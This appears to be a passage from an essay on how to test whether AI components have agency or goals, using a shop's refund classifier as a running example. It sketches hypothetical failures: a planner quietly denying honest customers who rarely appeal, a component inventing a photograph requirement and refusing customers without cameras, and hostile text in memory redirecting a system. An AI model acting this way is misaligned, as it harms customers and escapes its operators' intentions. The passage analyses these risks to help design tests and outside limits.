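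Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, extend the causal definition in a way that supports this reading. They require a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes, and they grade each ability. On their scale, a thermostat doesn't adapt at all. A language model adapts "contextually", using what is in the conversation without changing its internal numbers. A robotic gripper that updates its policy after failed grasps adapts "parametrically", as would the shop's classifier with its nightly training. They give the language model a low grade for its grasp of outcomes, which they describe as mere correlations between prompts and responses. That grade dates from March 2025 and may be too low for current models with tools.

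Recent experiments suggest that such models adapt better when they are told about a change than when they have to notice it themselves. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tests agents that work in a computer terminal by altering the software environment so that a previously successful strategy stops working, while the task stays the same. Performance drops, but describing the change in the instructions recovers a substantial part of the loss across models. Giving the models more time to reason often helps too, though not for every model. In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) test agents in environments with hidden rules that can change. The agents often reason well from good evidence but have trouble finding it and recognising when old evidence no longer holds.

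So the investigating version would probably pass if the shop told it what had changed, but would be less reliable if it had to work this out from its own cases. A note saying "Be stricter with refunds" would test only whether the model follows instructions. A better experiment uses the same past requests with three different briefings. One doesn't mention fraud, one explains that approved refunds now lead to false claims, and one reports a rise in gift-card fraud unrelated to refunds. If the model becomes equally strict after both fraud briefings, it is probably reacting to the mention of fraud and not to the consequences of approval.

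### Objections and replies

In a comment on Kenton's post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which announced the paper, Ryan Carey asks whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, answers that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, and that it inherits its agency from evolution, much as the thermostat does from its designers. Everitt would also like a notion of "proper agents", which can adapt without repeating their creation process. He thinks humans would qualify and an ant probably wouldn't, but he calls these thoughts half-developed.

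This answer is consistent, but it makes the test very easy to pass, because almost any designed object, even a doorstop, is an agent when combined with the process that created it. Asking what it would take to change the policy is more informative. Developers would have to start a new training project to change the frozen version's policy. The learning version's policy could change over a few nights without any human decision, and the investigating version's may change after only one new sentence in its notes. The shop would want to know this whether or not it calls any of them an agent.

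Carey also objects, more broadly, that the definition works only after someone has divided the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms, and he doubts that a formal way to do this exists for a physical system. Everitt responds with an example from the paper's appendix, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines. The payoff in the first round affects the gambler's policy in the second. If we drop the first round from the graph and merge each mechanism across the rounds, we get a direct edge from the payoff mechanism to the policy. So repetition gives a natural way to divide the variables. This is a good answer for the learning version, because it receives 1,000 requests a day.

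The test is less convincing for systems that can change their policy during an interaction. Commenting on *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov objects that the paper assumes policies stay fixed within a single interaction, whereas people and other reflective agents can switch policy after one event. The investigating version might do so too, for example when it reads a fraud notice halfway through a case.

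Leventov also argues that if nobody can intervene on a mechanism, or observe it apart from its effects, the modeller can imagine it to be anything. Everitt thinks the experiments only need to be possible in principle, because they are mainly useful for making informal arguments precise. That is reasonable for a theory of agency, but it doesn't help a shop that needs a result. The shop is better placed than most experimenters, though, because it can copy its training program, give the copy invented outcomes and see which classifier it produces.

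Even then, a negative result is meaningful only if information about the change reached the training data or the model's notes, so the shop has to check that it did. If staff usually need 90 days to discover a fraud, a two-week trial will show no adaptation even in a learning version that works perfectly.

The verdict also depends on the choice of variables, which is part of what Abel and colleagues mean by frame-dependence. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings. When the graph includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if they leave out correctness instead, it becomes the utility. Kenton expects that merging variables will usually not change whether a system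 contains any agency, though it can change the number of agents, but he says he has no results on this.

A constant reward fits any behaviour, so choosing one as the utility would also let any component pass the test. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a "non-trivial" agent as one that also behaves differently in at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This requirement alone rules out the frozen version.

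The procedure doesn't tell the shop which variables to include. When a modeller omits the real utility, the procedure labels the variables that directly influence it as utilities instead. If the shop's graph includes fraudulent refunds but not the money they cost, a component that aims to save money will seem to aim at preventing fraud. The shop might then trust it to handle honest customers' claims, and be surprised when it rejects them to save money.

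## Testing behaviour and internal structure for signs of a goal

Changing the consequences of a component's answers takes time, and the shop may have only a record of past decisions. It can still check whether a goal explains that record. Dennett's *intentional stance* is to treat a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict its behaviour by working out what such an agent would do. In the *physical stance*, we predict its behaviour from how it works. If the intentional stance gives better predictions, or nearly as good ones with much less effort, we have some reason to say that the system has a goal.

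*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares mechanical and goal-based descriptions in three examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so physics is the simpler account. For a thermostat, "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays well even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of the network would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

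The frozen refund classifier is as reactive as that network, so it may count as an agent under this test, although it failed the test of adapting to different consequences.

### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues turn the intentional stance into a calculation with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Their *device* maps inputs directly to outputs. Their *agent* usually picks the best action for some goal but sometimes makes mistakes. The observer lists possible devices and possible goals, gives each a weight, and calculates how probable each one makes the observed outputs. Call the weighted average M_d for the devices and M_g for the agents. If the observer starts with even odds, then

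P(agent | inputs and outputs) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

In the most general version, a device whose description takes ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), so every extra bit halves the weight. This penalises a description that just lists everything the system did.

Orseau and colleagues tried a simpler version in a grid with four coloured balloons as the only possible goals. The devices could react only to their last move and the square in front of them. The test classified a system that ran in circles as a device. It classified one that went straight to the magenta balloon as an agent, with odds of about 940 to 1. A system could also pursue its goal quite badly and still count as an agent. One took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but it passed because a simple device would have been unlikely to get there at all.

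Suppose the shop applies this to 20 refund decisions. The agent hypothesis is that the component tries to minimise the shop's losses, and it gives each observed answer a probability of 0.9. The device hypothesis is a short list of conditions on price and days since delivery, and it gives each answer a probability of 0.8. The ratio is

(0.9 / 0.8)²⁰ = 1.125²⁰ ≈ 10.5

The evidence favours the agent hypothesis by about 10.5 to 1. Starting from even odds, the probability of an agent is 10.5 / 11.5, or about 91 percent.

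If the shop knows that the component is a small classifier, it might start by considering a device ten times as likely as an agent, instead of giving them even odds. With prior odds of 1 to 10, the new odds are 10.5 × 1/10, or 1.05 to 1, which leaves the two hypotheses nearly even. Another 20 decisions with the same probabilities would bring the odds to about 11 to 1, so with enough data the starting odds matter little.

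Even with more data, the result depends on which devices the observer considers. If adding a condition about earlier refunds lets the device give each answer a probability of 0.9, the agent's advantage disappears. An engineer could also use the classifier itself as the device hypothesis. It predicts every answer with certainty, so the evidence would favour the device by about 8 to 1, before any penalty for its length. An engineer who can run the classifier doesn't need to think about its goal, but a customer who can't run it might predict it best by assuming it has one. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer and describe the probability as subjective.

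### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with chance instead of with a device. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, and has three steps:

1. Choose a candidate goal and express it as a utility function, which gives each outcome a score.
2. For every average score that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies model agents that pursue the goal with different amounts of skill.
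3. Find the model policy that best predicts the system's actual decisions, and subtract how well a uniformly random guess predicts them.

As a formula:

MEG = max over q of E[ Σ ( log q(D | inputs) − log(1/k) ) ]

Here q is one of the model policies, D is a decision, k is the number of options for that decision, and the sum runs over all decisions. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour.

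Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best model policy also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gets ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A refund component that picked the cheaper of two answers 80 percent of the time would also score 0.19 per decision for the goal of saving money, if every mistake cost the same.

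A policy that acts at random scores zero, and so does any policy whose decisions can't affect the goal. But a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because always failing is as unlikely to happen by chance as always succeeding. MacDermott and colleagues mention that such policies could get a negative score instead.

They also tested the measure in a small grid with a cliff. The score fell as they made the policy more random. It also fell as they made the goal easier to reach, because success is weak evidence of a purpose when many policies would succeed.

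The score also depends on which cases the system meets. Suppose the four fields make it obvious which claims are honest, but the component ignores them and approves everything. On a day when 95 percent of claims are honest, it is right 95 percent of the time and scores 0.49 per decision for the goal of deciding correctly. On a test set with equal numbers of honest and false claims, it scores zero. The shop should therefore choose test cases where pursuing the goal and following a simple habit lead to different answers.

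The score also depends on the choice of variables. Any policy that always gives the same output for the same input gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing exactly those outputs. A component may also score near zero because nobody thought of the goal it pursues. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise treating a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none. The calculation also requires running other policies in the same environment, so the shop would need a simulation of its customers as well as its records.

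### What a good fit leaves open

Kenton and colleagues make two objections to the approach of Orseau and colleagues, which they interpret as a test of whether a system's behaviour can be described more briefly by using a goal. One is that there is nothing to compress if the system has very few possible behaviours. Suppose each of the classifier's four fields had only two values. There would be 16 possible requests and 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, ways to answer them, so a complete table of answers would take only about 25 bits. A description of a goal and how to pursue it is unlikely to be shorter.

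This is a serious problem for very small components, but the real classifier takes prices and dates, so its table would be far longer. MEG partly avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on compression. But a score of 0.69 from a single choice means odds of only 2 to 1 over a random guess, so the shop would still need many decisions.

The other objection, as with the rock in the pipe, is that behaviour can be optimal by accident. Collecting more records from the same conditions doesn't solve this problem. MacDermott and colleagues accept the objection and suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from ones that merely coincide with them in the observed cases. So a good fit is best used to choose candidate goals for those experiments.

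Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any of these measures could be objective. One of their arguments is that the same behaviour can fit goals described at different levels of detail. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. Similarly, the refund component might aim to reduce all fraud, or only the fraud that staff discover within 90 days. They also argue that the calculations become intractable when several agents respond to each other, which matters here because fraudsters respond to refund decisions. They conclude that a measurement shows how well a model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system.

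Rajcic and Søgaard are probably right that behaviour can't settle every fine distinction between goals, but the shop only has to separate goals that would lead to different decisions in cases it cares about. It can often construct a case that separates them, such as a fraud that staff will discover only after 100 days. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, as long as users state the assumptions.

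### Does agent-like behaviour need an agent-like interior?

So far we have treated the component as a closed box. The *agent structure problem*, which John Wentworth described in 2022, is the question of when agent-like behaviour implies that there is something agent-like inside the box. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, from a research project in early 2024, proposes three parts to look for: a model of the world, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values used to select among those results.

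Good behaviour alone doesn't prove that a system has this structure. For any policy, a *lookup table* could list every sequence of observations with the action that the policy would take next. The table would behave identically but contain no planner. However, it would have to be very long. With ten possible observations at each step, there are a million possible sequences after six steps. We could therefore exclude tables by considering only policies with short descriptions, or by testing policies in new environments for which a table has no entries.

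Simple habits might still pass these filters. In a maze without loops, a policy of keeping to the left wall always finds the exit, but nobody would say that it plans. The environments have to be varied enough that such habits fail. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* acknowledges that there is no theorem or even a precise conjecture, since nobody has defined "agent structure" well enough. It also says that a disproof is possible.

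Reinforcement learning researchers often call any learned policy an "agent". Some AI safety researchers object that this suggests the policy considers outcomes and chooses among them, before anyone has checked whether it does. A policy network is a function that takes an observation and returns probabilities for actions. These critics prefer to call the function a "policy", and they think only a running system that applies it repeatedly and carries out its actions could be an agent.

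Treating the running system as an agent often predicts its behaviour well, and defenders of the word "agent" can cite this. But it only justifies a claim about outward behaviour, and the objection is about what happens inside the system. The practical danger for the shop is that a supplier sells it a "refund agent" trained to reduce losses, and everyone assumes that the component wants to reduce losses.

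### When competence implies a world model

For one of the three parts, the world model, there is now a theorem. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that the policy of a sufficiently capable and general agent contains an approximate model of its environment. By a world model they mean the probability that each action leads from one state to another. They make these assumptions:

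- The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and at least two actions. Its probabilities don't change, and the agent sees its current state completely.
- The agent takes a goal as an input, and always chooses the same action for the same goal and history.
- The agent is competent at all goals up to some *depth* n, which is the number of subgoals it has to achieve in order. Its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

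Anyone who can put questions to the policy can then estimate each probability p with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If p = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06 for n = 101, 0.19 for n = 11, and 0.60 for n = 2. The bound for n = 2 is almost uninformative.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose an action works 70 percent of the time. We give the agent a task in which it takes this action 100 times, and its first move commits it to aiming for either at most r successes or more than r. When r is small, a competent agent chooses "more than r". As we raise r, it switches to the other goal at about r = 70. We can therefore infer the probability from the switching point without looking inside the agent.

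The result seems to hold fairly well when its assumptions are relaxed. Richens and colleagues trained agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the competence assumption, but the recovered models still became more accurate as the agents mastered deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or choose at random. For agents that choose at random, the estimate is less accurate and δ has to be below one half.

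The theorem's guarantee does not extend to short-sighted policies. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve on the next step, nobody can recover even partial information about the probabilities from its policy. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

The frozen refund classifier answers in one step and doesn't take a goal as an input. However accurate it is, the theorem gives us no reason to think that it contains a model of customers or fraud, though it doesn't rule one out. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) has a weaker result for narrow components that work in several steps: competence at a fixed range of tasks implies a partial world model, but again only if the tasks consist of several subtasks in order. The investigating version comes closest to meeting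 the theorems' conditions, because it can follow varied instructions over many steps. But its environment includes customers whose habits change and whose honesty it can't observe, so the theorems are at most suggestive.

Having a world model also doesn't show that a system has a goal. A weather forecasting program uses a model of the atmosphere but doesn't act to bring about rain. Richens and colleagues take the agent's goals as given and warn that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan.

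### Looking inside a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for examining a system's internal structure directly. A system may have the goal but fail because it lacks an ability. And a system with the wrong goal may behave well in a test because doing so serves that goal.

In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, had to reach a goal square in small mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves went towards the key. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether the model had a second goal or a habit of treating keys as important.

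The researchers then trained probes, which are small programs that extract particular information from the numbers a model computes. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the model and the goal, as well as the model's plans for several moves ahead. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. So if a wrong move would have been right on the model's own inaccurate map, the model probably had the goal but misjudged where things were.

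A probe may find information that the model doesn't use. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. They did no better than chance. They argue that many different internal structures can serve the same goal, so there may be no general signature of a goal. I think this is a good reason to doubt a universal goal detector, but weaker evidence against probing a single model on a known task. The shop may not be able to use probes at all, because they need access to the model's internal numbers, which a supplier may not provide.

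### A lookup table and a planner with the same answers

Suppose two refund components gave the same answers to all of last year's 365,000 requests. One is a lookup table, and the other is a planner that predicts what each answer would cost the shop and chooses the cheapest. The agent-or-device comparison and MEG each give the same result for both components, because these tests use only inputs and outputs.

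Now the shop shortens the time limit for appeals, which is one of the inputs, from 30 days to 7. The table has no entry for 7 days, so it returns an error or a default answer. The planner predicts that fewer customers will manage to appeal in time, so denying honest claims will be cheaper, and it starts to deny more of them. It is still doing well at its goal, but that goal was never quite what the shop wanted. Kenton and colleagues give this kind of danger as a reason for identifying agents, because goal-directed behaviour can go badly wrong in conditions that its designers didn't anticipate.

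The table's failure is also easier to notice, because a missing entry can raise an alarm. The planner returns "deny" in the usual format, and its mistakes all affect customers who are unlikely to complain. A better planner would find more of these customers.

The difference in structure matters much less if the shop can test every possible input. Suppose the frozen classifier receives one of 20 price bands, 30 numbers of days since delivery, 8 reasons and 6 counts of earlier refunds. That makes 28,800 possible requests, and the shop could inspect the answer to each one. If a table and a planner agree on all of them, no future request can make them disagree. Their answers may become outdated, but in the same way for both.

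The investigating version reads free text and photographs and can choose its own next step, so nobody can list all its inputs. The shop should therefore take even moderate evidence of a goal seriously. Before letting the component pay or refuse anyone under a new rule, the shop could run old cases with that rule and check whether denials rise among customers who rarely appeal.

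## Checking how much is decided while the system runs

The shop may know a component's goal but not the steps it will take to reach it. In one case the investigating version might check the courier's record and approve the refund. In the next it might ask for a photograph, find it unclear and ask for another. Its developers wrote neither sequence. By contrast, the frozen classifier's response to every possible request was fixed before the first customer wrote in.

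Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, bases a definition of agency on this difference. A system *executes* a policy if the mapping from observations to actions exists before the situation arises, and *generates* one if it works out a course of action during the task, using its goal, observations, memory and tools.

### From fixed procedures to open-ended generators

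Foster treats the difference as a matter of degree and names four points along a range. For refunds, they might look like this:

- *Fixed procedure.* Approve every claim under 20 dollars and escalate the rest.
- *Parameterised policy.* Calculate a score from four fields and compare it with a threshold. The form of the calculation is fixed, but developers or a training program can adjust its numbers.
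- *Planner or synthesiser.* Engineers specify what each check costs and how likely each result is. The program then searches for the cheapest sequence of checks that settles the claim.
- *Open-ended policy generator.* The system receives an instruction such as "settle this claim under the shop's rules", along with descriptions of its tools, and works out what to do.

With each step along the range, the system decides more of its behaviour while it runs. Foster reserves the word "agency" for the far end, where most of the behaviour is decided at runtime, but gives no measure of where that end begins.

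Learning systems make the distinction less clear. A program that learns from rewards may behave in ways its designers never expected, and a trained language model is a fixed mathematical function. Foster accepts both points, so the criterion is whether designers had to supply a model of the task or list the relevant behaviours in advance, not whether the system's behaviour is surprising.

As in the test of adapting to different consequences, the result for the investigating version depends on how we describe its policy. This version counts as generating a policy only if we describe the policy in terms of lookups, questions and refunds. The shop has good reason to prefer that description, because it pays for those things and is responsible for them.

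The learning version is easier to classify. Its answers can change every night, but it always takes four fields and returns one of three answers. Foster counts adaptive controllers, which adjust the numbers in a control rule of fixed form, among the systems that execute policies, and the learning version probably belongs there too.

### Foster's four elements and what they exclude

Foster describes an agent by four elements, written (G, Π, M, E):

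- G is the goal, which may be incomplete and may change.
- Π is the policy generator. It may produce a whole plan, a single action or a revised subgoal.
- M is memory that lasts from one interaction to the next and affects later behaviour.
- E is the environment interface, meaning the actions the system can take and the observations it can receive.

In the investigating version, G is to settle the claim under the shop's rules, and Π is the language model with its instructions. M is the record of the case so far. E consists of the order lookup, the courier's tracking record, messages to the customer and the three possible answers. Foster offers the four elements as a conceptual breakdown and leaves a formal model for later work.

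The definition excludes some systems that people might call agents. A stateless language model starts afresh with every prompt, so it has no memory and pursues no goal across interactions. A robot that follows a set path has no policy generator, because engineers chose its path beforehand.

The third exclusion, the Kubernetes operator, is more surprising. Kubernetes is software that runs programs across many computers, and an operator is a program that keeps some of those programs in a desired state. If three copies of a program should be running and one crashes, the operator might start another. It can do this for months without help. Foster still excludes it because its developers specified in advance which corrections it would make. Acting without supervision towards a desired state is therefore not enough to make a system an agent in this sense.

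The memory requirement makes the investigating version a borderline case. It remembers the customer's earlier messages while a case is open but starts the next case without them. It meets the requirement if "interaction" means a single message, but not if it means a whole case. Foster's example of a clear agent keeps context across conversations, which suggests the stricter reading.

### Is this just planning?

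Programs have made plans for decades. Remote Agent, which controlled a spacecraft about 25 years ago, planned in response to its goals and the craft's changing condition. A sceptic might therefore say that generating a policy is only a new name for planning.

Foster replies that a classical planner needs an explicit model before it starts. Engineers have to define the possible states, the available actions and the effect of each action, and the planner searches within that model. A system built on a language model has to act without much of this information, and while it runs it also has to judge which observations matter, what a tool will do and whether it can undo an action.

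This is a good reply for a system that works on unfamiliar websites. It is less convincing for the investigating version, which has a handful of well-documented tools. The shop could write down what an order lookup returns and how often courier records are wrong, and a classical planner could use that to choose between the two checks. The shop would have much more trouble modelling what a blurred photograph of a mug shows, or whether a customer's reply avoids the question. So the component is close to a planner for some steps and close to an open-ended generator for others. Its place on the range depends on its tools and surroundings as well as on the language model inside it.

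### Other places to draw the line

Reid and colleagues use a much more inclusive test. A system passes if it plans, acts, observes the result and repeats. Self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation all pass. A Kubernetes operator presumably would too, since it repeatedly compares the actual state with the desired one and corrects the difference. On Foster's range, a chess engine is a planner because it searches within rules that its programmers supplied.

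The two sides agree about more than their definitions suggest. Reid and colleagues also think that language models differ from narrower systems because they are general-purpose, and they limit their analysis to agents built on such models, but they don't make generality part of the meaning of "agent". They want to help organisations control failures that arise when agents interact. An inclusive test helps with this because it is quick to apply and because fixed programs can interact badly too. Foster's own example of harmful interaction is the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated traders amplified a market collapse, although Foster classes automated trading systems as executing policies. A shop that used Foster's definition to decide which programs need a spending limit could overlook a simple program that can empty an account.

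Bent, whose purpose is clearer communication, sets three minimum requirements:

- The system has a measurable and lasting effect on its environment.
- It pursues goals that adapt to circumstances, by planning and carrying out several steps.
- It keeps a representation of its environment that persists between interactions and influences its decisions.

Bent counts an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner as an agent, though a weak one. It stores a map, finds its way around obstacles and returns to its charger when the battery is low. Foster's definition would probably exclude the vacuum, since engineers supplied both the kind of map and the ways of using the map. Bent treats language models with tools as an edge case. Whether one counts as an agent depends on how developers implement the tools and the record of the current state, so two systems with the same general design can be classified differently.

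*Functional agency*, Miehling and colleagues' extension of the causal definition, requires less independence. Its three conditions (action, a model of outcomes and adaptation) require autonomy only in choosing the means, so someone else may set the goal.

Miehling and colleagues grade action from lowest to highest as reactive, as in a thermostat, dependent on an estimate of the current state, as in a self-driving car, or drawing on flexible knowledge, as in people. They grade a model of outcomes by whether it contains only correlations, predicts the effects of interventions, or supports reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Their larger aim is to use these grades to explain how a system might come to have more agency than its parts. The grades also show that a component can be strong on one condition and weak on another. For example, the learning version adapts by changing its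 own numbers, which ranks above using context, but its action is purely reactive.

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) is mainly concerned with whether a system's behaviour is authorised and whether someone can hold it to account. The paper therefore separates being an agent from having a *mandate*, a revocable record of what the system may do on someone's behalf. Even a thermostat has a minimal mandate, because the person who sets the temperature gives it a task that they can change or cancel. Ferreira uses the term *delegated system* for a system that has a mandate but falls short of agency, such as a thermostat, a scheduled automation rule or a typical chatbot.

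To be an agent, a system needs at least a partial form of five elements: lasting commitments, perception of its situation, appraisal of what matters in that situation, selection among permitted behaviours, and revision in the light of feedback. Appraisal is the hardest to establish, and Ferreira sets two conditions for it. The system has to evaluate its input using something it keeps separately from that input, such as a model of the task. It also has to weigh how much the situation matters, so checking a fixed rule is not enough. An assistant meets only the first condition if it always passes on a message when the sender is on a stored list of important people and the calendar shows a meeting.

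These conditions leave some borderline cases. Ferreira classifies language-model harnesses, considered as a general approach, as delegated systems because they include no such appraisal, but classifies a coding agent that uses tools as a delegated agent. When a verdict depends on a single doubtful element, Ferreira recommends flagging it and, where useful, giving the alternative verdict. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, so we don't yet know how often two assessors would agree.

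### The three refund versions compared

In this table, the learning version includes its nightly training, and the investigating version includes its harness but keeps no notes between cases.

| Test | Frozen version | Learning version | Investigating version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster | No: its policy existed before deployment | No: retraining changes only its numbers | Borderline: it forgets each case |
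| Bent | No: it maps fields straight to an answer | No: it doesn't plan several steps | Borderline: its picture of the case doesn't persist |
| Miehling and colleagues | No: it can't adapt to changed outcomes | Probably: training responds to changed outcomes | Yes: it adapts to new information in context |
| Ferreira | No: it judges four fields in isolation | No: it still judges each request in isolation | Borderline: it may not weigh what matters |
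| Reid and colleagues | No: it answers once and stops | Unclear: its nightly cycle involves little planning | Yes: it plans, acts, observes and repeats |

Ferreira requires the system to use stored knowledge to interpret its input, and says that merely retrieving information into the input doesn't count. The number of earlier refunds, one of the classifier's four fields, doesn't meet this requirement because it is only retrieved into the input.

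The frozen version fails all five tests, so the shop can safely call it a capability in this sense. The shop still needs to record what the classifier may decide and who can withdraw that permission. Ferreira's label "delegated system" is useful here because it makes clear that a component can need a mandate even if it isn't an agent. The learning version passes some tests and fails others because it changes a great deal between days but decides nothing about its own steps. The investigating version's results on Foster's and Bent's tests could change if the shop let it keep notes.

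### Testing a policy and testing a generator

Foster's range is useful because it shows what the shop can test before deployment. If a policy is fixed, the mapping from situations to answers already exists, however complicated it is, and the shop can examine it. If the classifier is small enough, the shop can even check every possible request. If the system generates its policy during the case, the course of action for a future customer doesn't exist yet. The shop can test only the generator, which it does by giving it many cases and looking at what it produces.

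Suppose the investigating version can take four kinds of step before it answers: look up the order, check the courier's record, ask a question or request a photograph. If it takes at most seven such steps and then gives one of three answers, there are

3 × (4⁰ + 4¹ + … + 4⁷) = 65,535

possible sequences. The shop could list them all, but that wouldn't help much, since the component can word each question in countless ways and customers can reply in countless more.

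Old requests are also less useful for testing a generator. The shop's records contain what customers wrote to its staff, but not how they would have answered questions the staff never asked, so an old case can't continue once the component asks a new question. The shop then needs simulated customers, people playing customers, or a cautious trial with real customers.

Such tests give only statistical evidence. A generator that makes a serious mistake in one case out of 1,000 has about a 5 percent chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of getting through 3,000 independent tests without one, so passing them all is decent evidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. At 1,000 requests a day, however, a rate just below that would still mean nearly one serious mistake a day. The estimate also assumes that the test cases resemble real ones, which is doubtful if fraudsters change their methods.

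This contrast is one of degree. A fixed photograph classifier also needs statistical tests, because nobody can check every possible input. But its developers can test it on old photographs, because it doesn't select its next input.

For the most serious mistakes, Foster suggests using a *safety envelope*, a set of acceptable states that the system must never leave. Proving that an open-ended generator stays inside may be impossible, because we would have to consider every policy it might produce. Foster therefore recommends enforcing the important limits outside the generator, in a small mechanism that developers can verify. In the shop, the payment system could reject any refund larger than the amount the customer paid, and any second refund for the same item. If that check works and the component has no other way to send money, neither mistake can happen, whatever the model produces.

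An outside check of this kind works only for limits that a simple program can recognise. It can stop a refund of 1,000 dollars for a 12-dollar mug, but it can't detect that the component has wrongly refused an honest customer. For those decisions, the shop still has to rely on tests and reviewing a sample of cases. Foster adds that reviewers may need to judge a decision by the information, time and resources available when the system made it. For example, approving a false claim supported by an excellent forged photograph is a different failure from approving one without opening the photograph.

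### Changes that move a component along the range

A component can move along the range without any change to its model. The shop should reconsider its classification, and repeat its tests, after changes like these:

- **Added memory.** Suppose the investigating version starts to keep notes between cases. It then meets Foster's memory requirement on either reading, and its answer to one customer may depend on what another wrote last week. Tests that start with empty notes no longer cover its behaviour. Foster also warns that hostile text in memory can redirect a system long after the system first read it.
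- **Added tools.** With two more kinds of step, such as offering a voucher or writing to the courier, the 65,535 sequences become 1,007,769. A tool that the component discovers for itself is a bigger change than one its developers documented, because nobody has described its effects beforehand.
- **Permission to set subgoals.** The component might decide that settling claims fairly requires a photograph from every customer, and then refuse people who have no camera. Foster asks who may create or change a goal, which constraints a subgoal inherits and when a system should abandon a goal. The shop should answer these questions before it grants the permission.
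- **Permission to start work unasked.** A component that watches for late deliveries and offers refunds on its own initiative decides when to act as well as how. Ferreira regards this as central to fuller forms of agency, though a system that acts only on command can still meet the minimum.

Foster distinguishes what a system can do from what it has authority to do, so permission to pay is separate from all of these. A fixed procedure can have authority over large sums, while an open-ended generator might be allowed only to write drafts.

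Making a component more accurate doesn't alone move it along the range, and neither does replacing it with a larger classifier that still turns four fields into one answer. The shop can move a component back along the range. If developers find in the records that the investigating version nearly always looks up the order and then the courier's record, they can write those two steps into the program and leave the model to decide only what to do next. The system loses some flexibility in unusual cases, but developers can test the fixed part like any other software.

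## When the assembled system is an agent and its parts are not

A system can pursue a goal even if every part of it follows a fixed rule. The thermostat failed to adapt when someone rewired its heater to cool the room, but a slightly larger system built from parts about as simple as the thermostat does adapt.

In this system, a predictor estimates the temperature that each heater setting from 0 to 10 will produce. A selector compares the eleven estimates and applies the setting whose estimate is closest to 20 degrees. Every hour, a fitting program compares the latest estimate with the actual temperature and corrects the predictor. Without heating, the room would be at 10 degrees, and each step on the dial adds 2 degrees, so the selector chooses setting 5. After the rewiring, each step removes 2 degrees, and setting 5 brings the room down to 0. The system can no longer warm the room, but the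 fitting program corrects the predictor, and the selector soon chooses setting 0, which stops the cooling.

No part would do this alone. The predictor does not favour any temperature. The selector would keep choosing setting 5 if nothing corrected the predictor, and the fitting program improves the estimates whether the room is warm or freezing. At most, the predictor and the fitting program together resemble the critic in the actor–critic example, whose only aim is accuracy. The whole system also passes the other part of Kenton and colleagues' test, which concerns what happens when a system's choices stop having effects. The predictor would come to predict the same temperature for every setting, so the selector would have no basis for choosing one over another.

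A predictor that seems harmless can become part of an agent once someone connects it to an actuator, which is anything that acts on the surroundings. The click model in the recommendation system was such a predictor.

### How the refund system could come to steer itself

The shop could build the same arrangement without noticing. Suppose its classifier doesn't change during the day, and the finance department enters a target of 400 refunds a day in a settings file. Each night, a retraining job produces several candidate classifiers, from lenient to strict. The job uses recent records to estimate how many refunds each would lead to the next day, and installs the one with the estimate closest to 400.

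In a normal week, 400 of the 1,000 daily requests are honest and the classifier approves about 400. Then a courier strike raises daily requests to 1,500, of which 600 are honest. The old classifier would approve about 600, so the job installs a stricter one and approvals return to 400. At least 200 honest customers a day now go without a refund.

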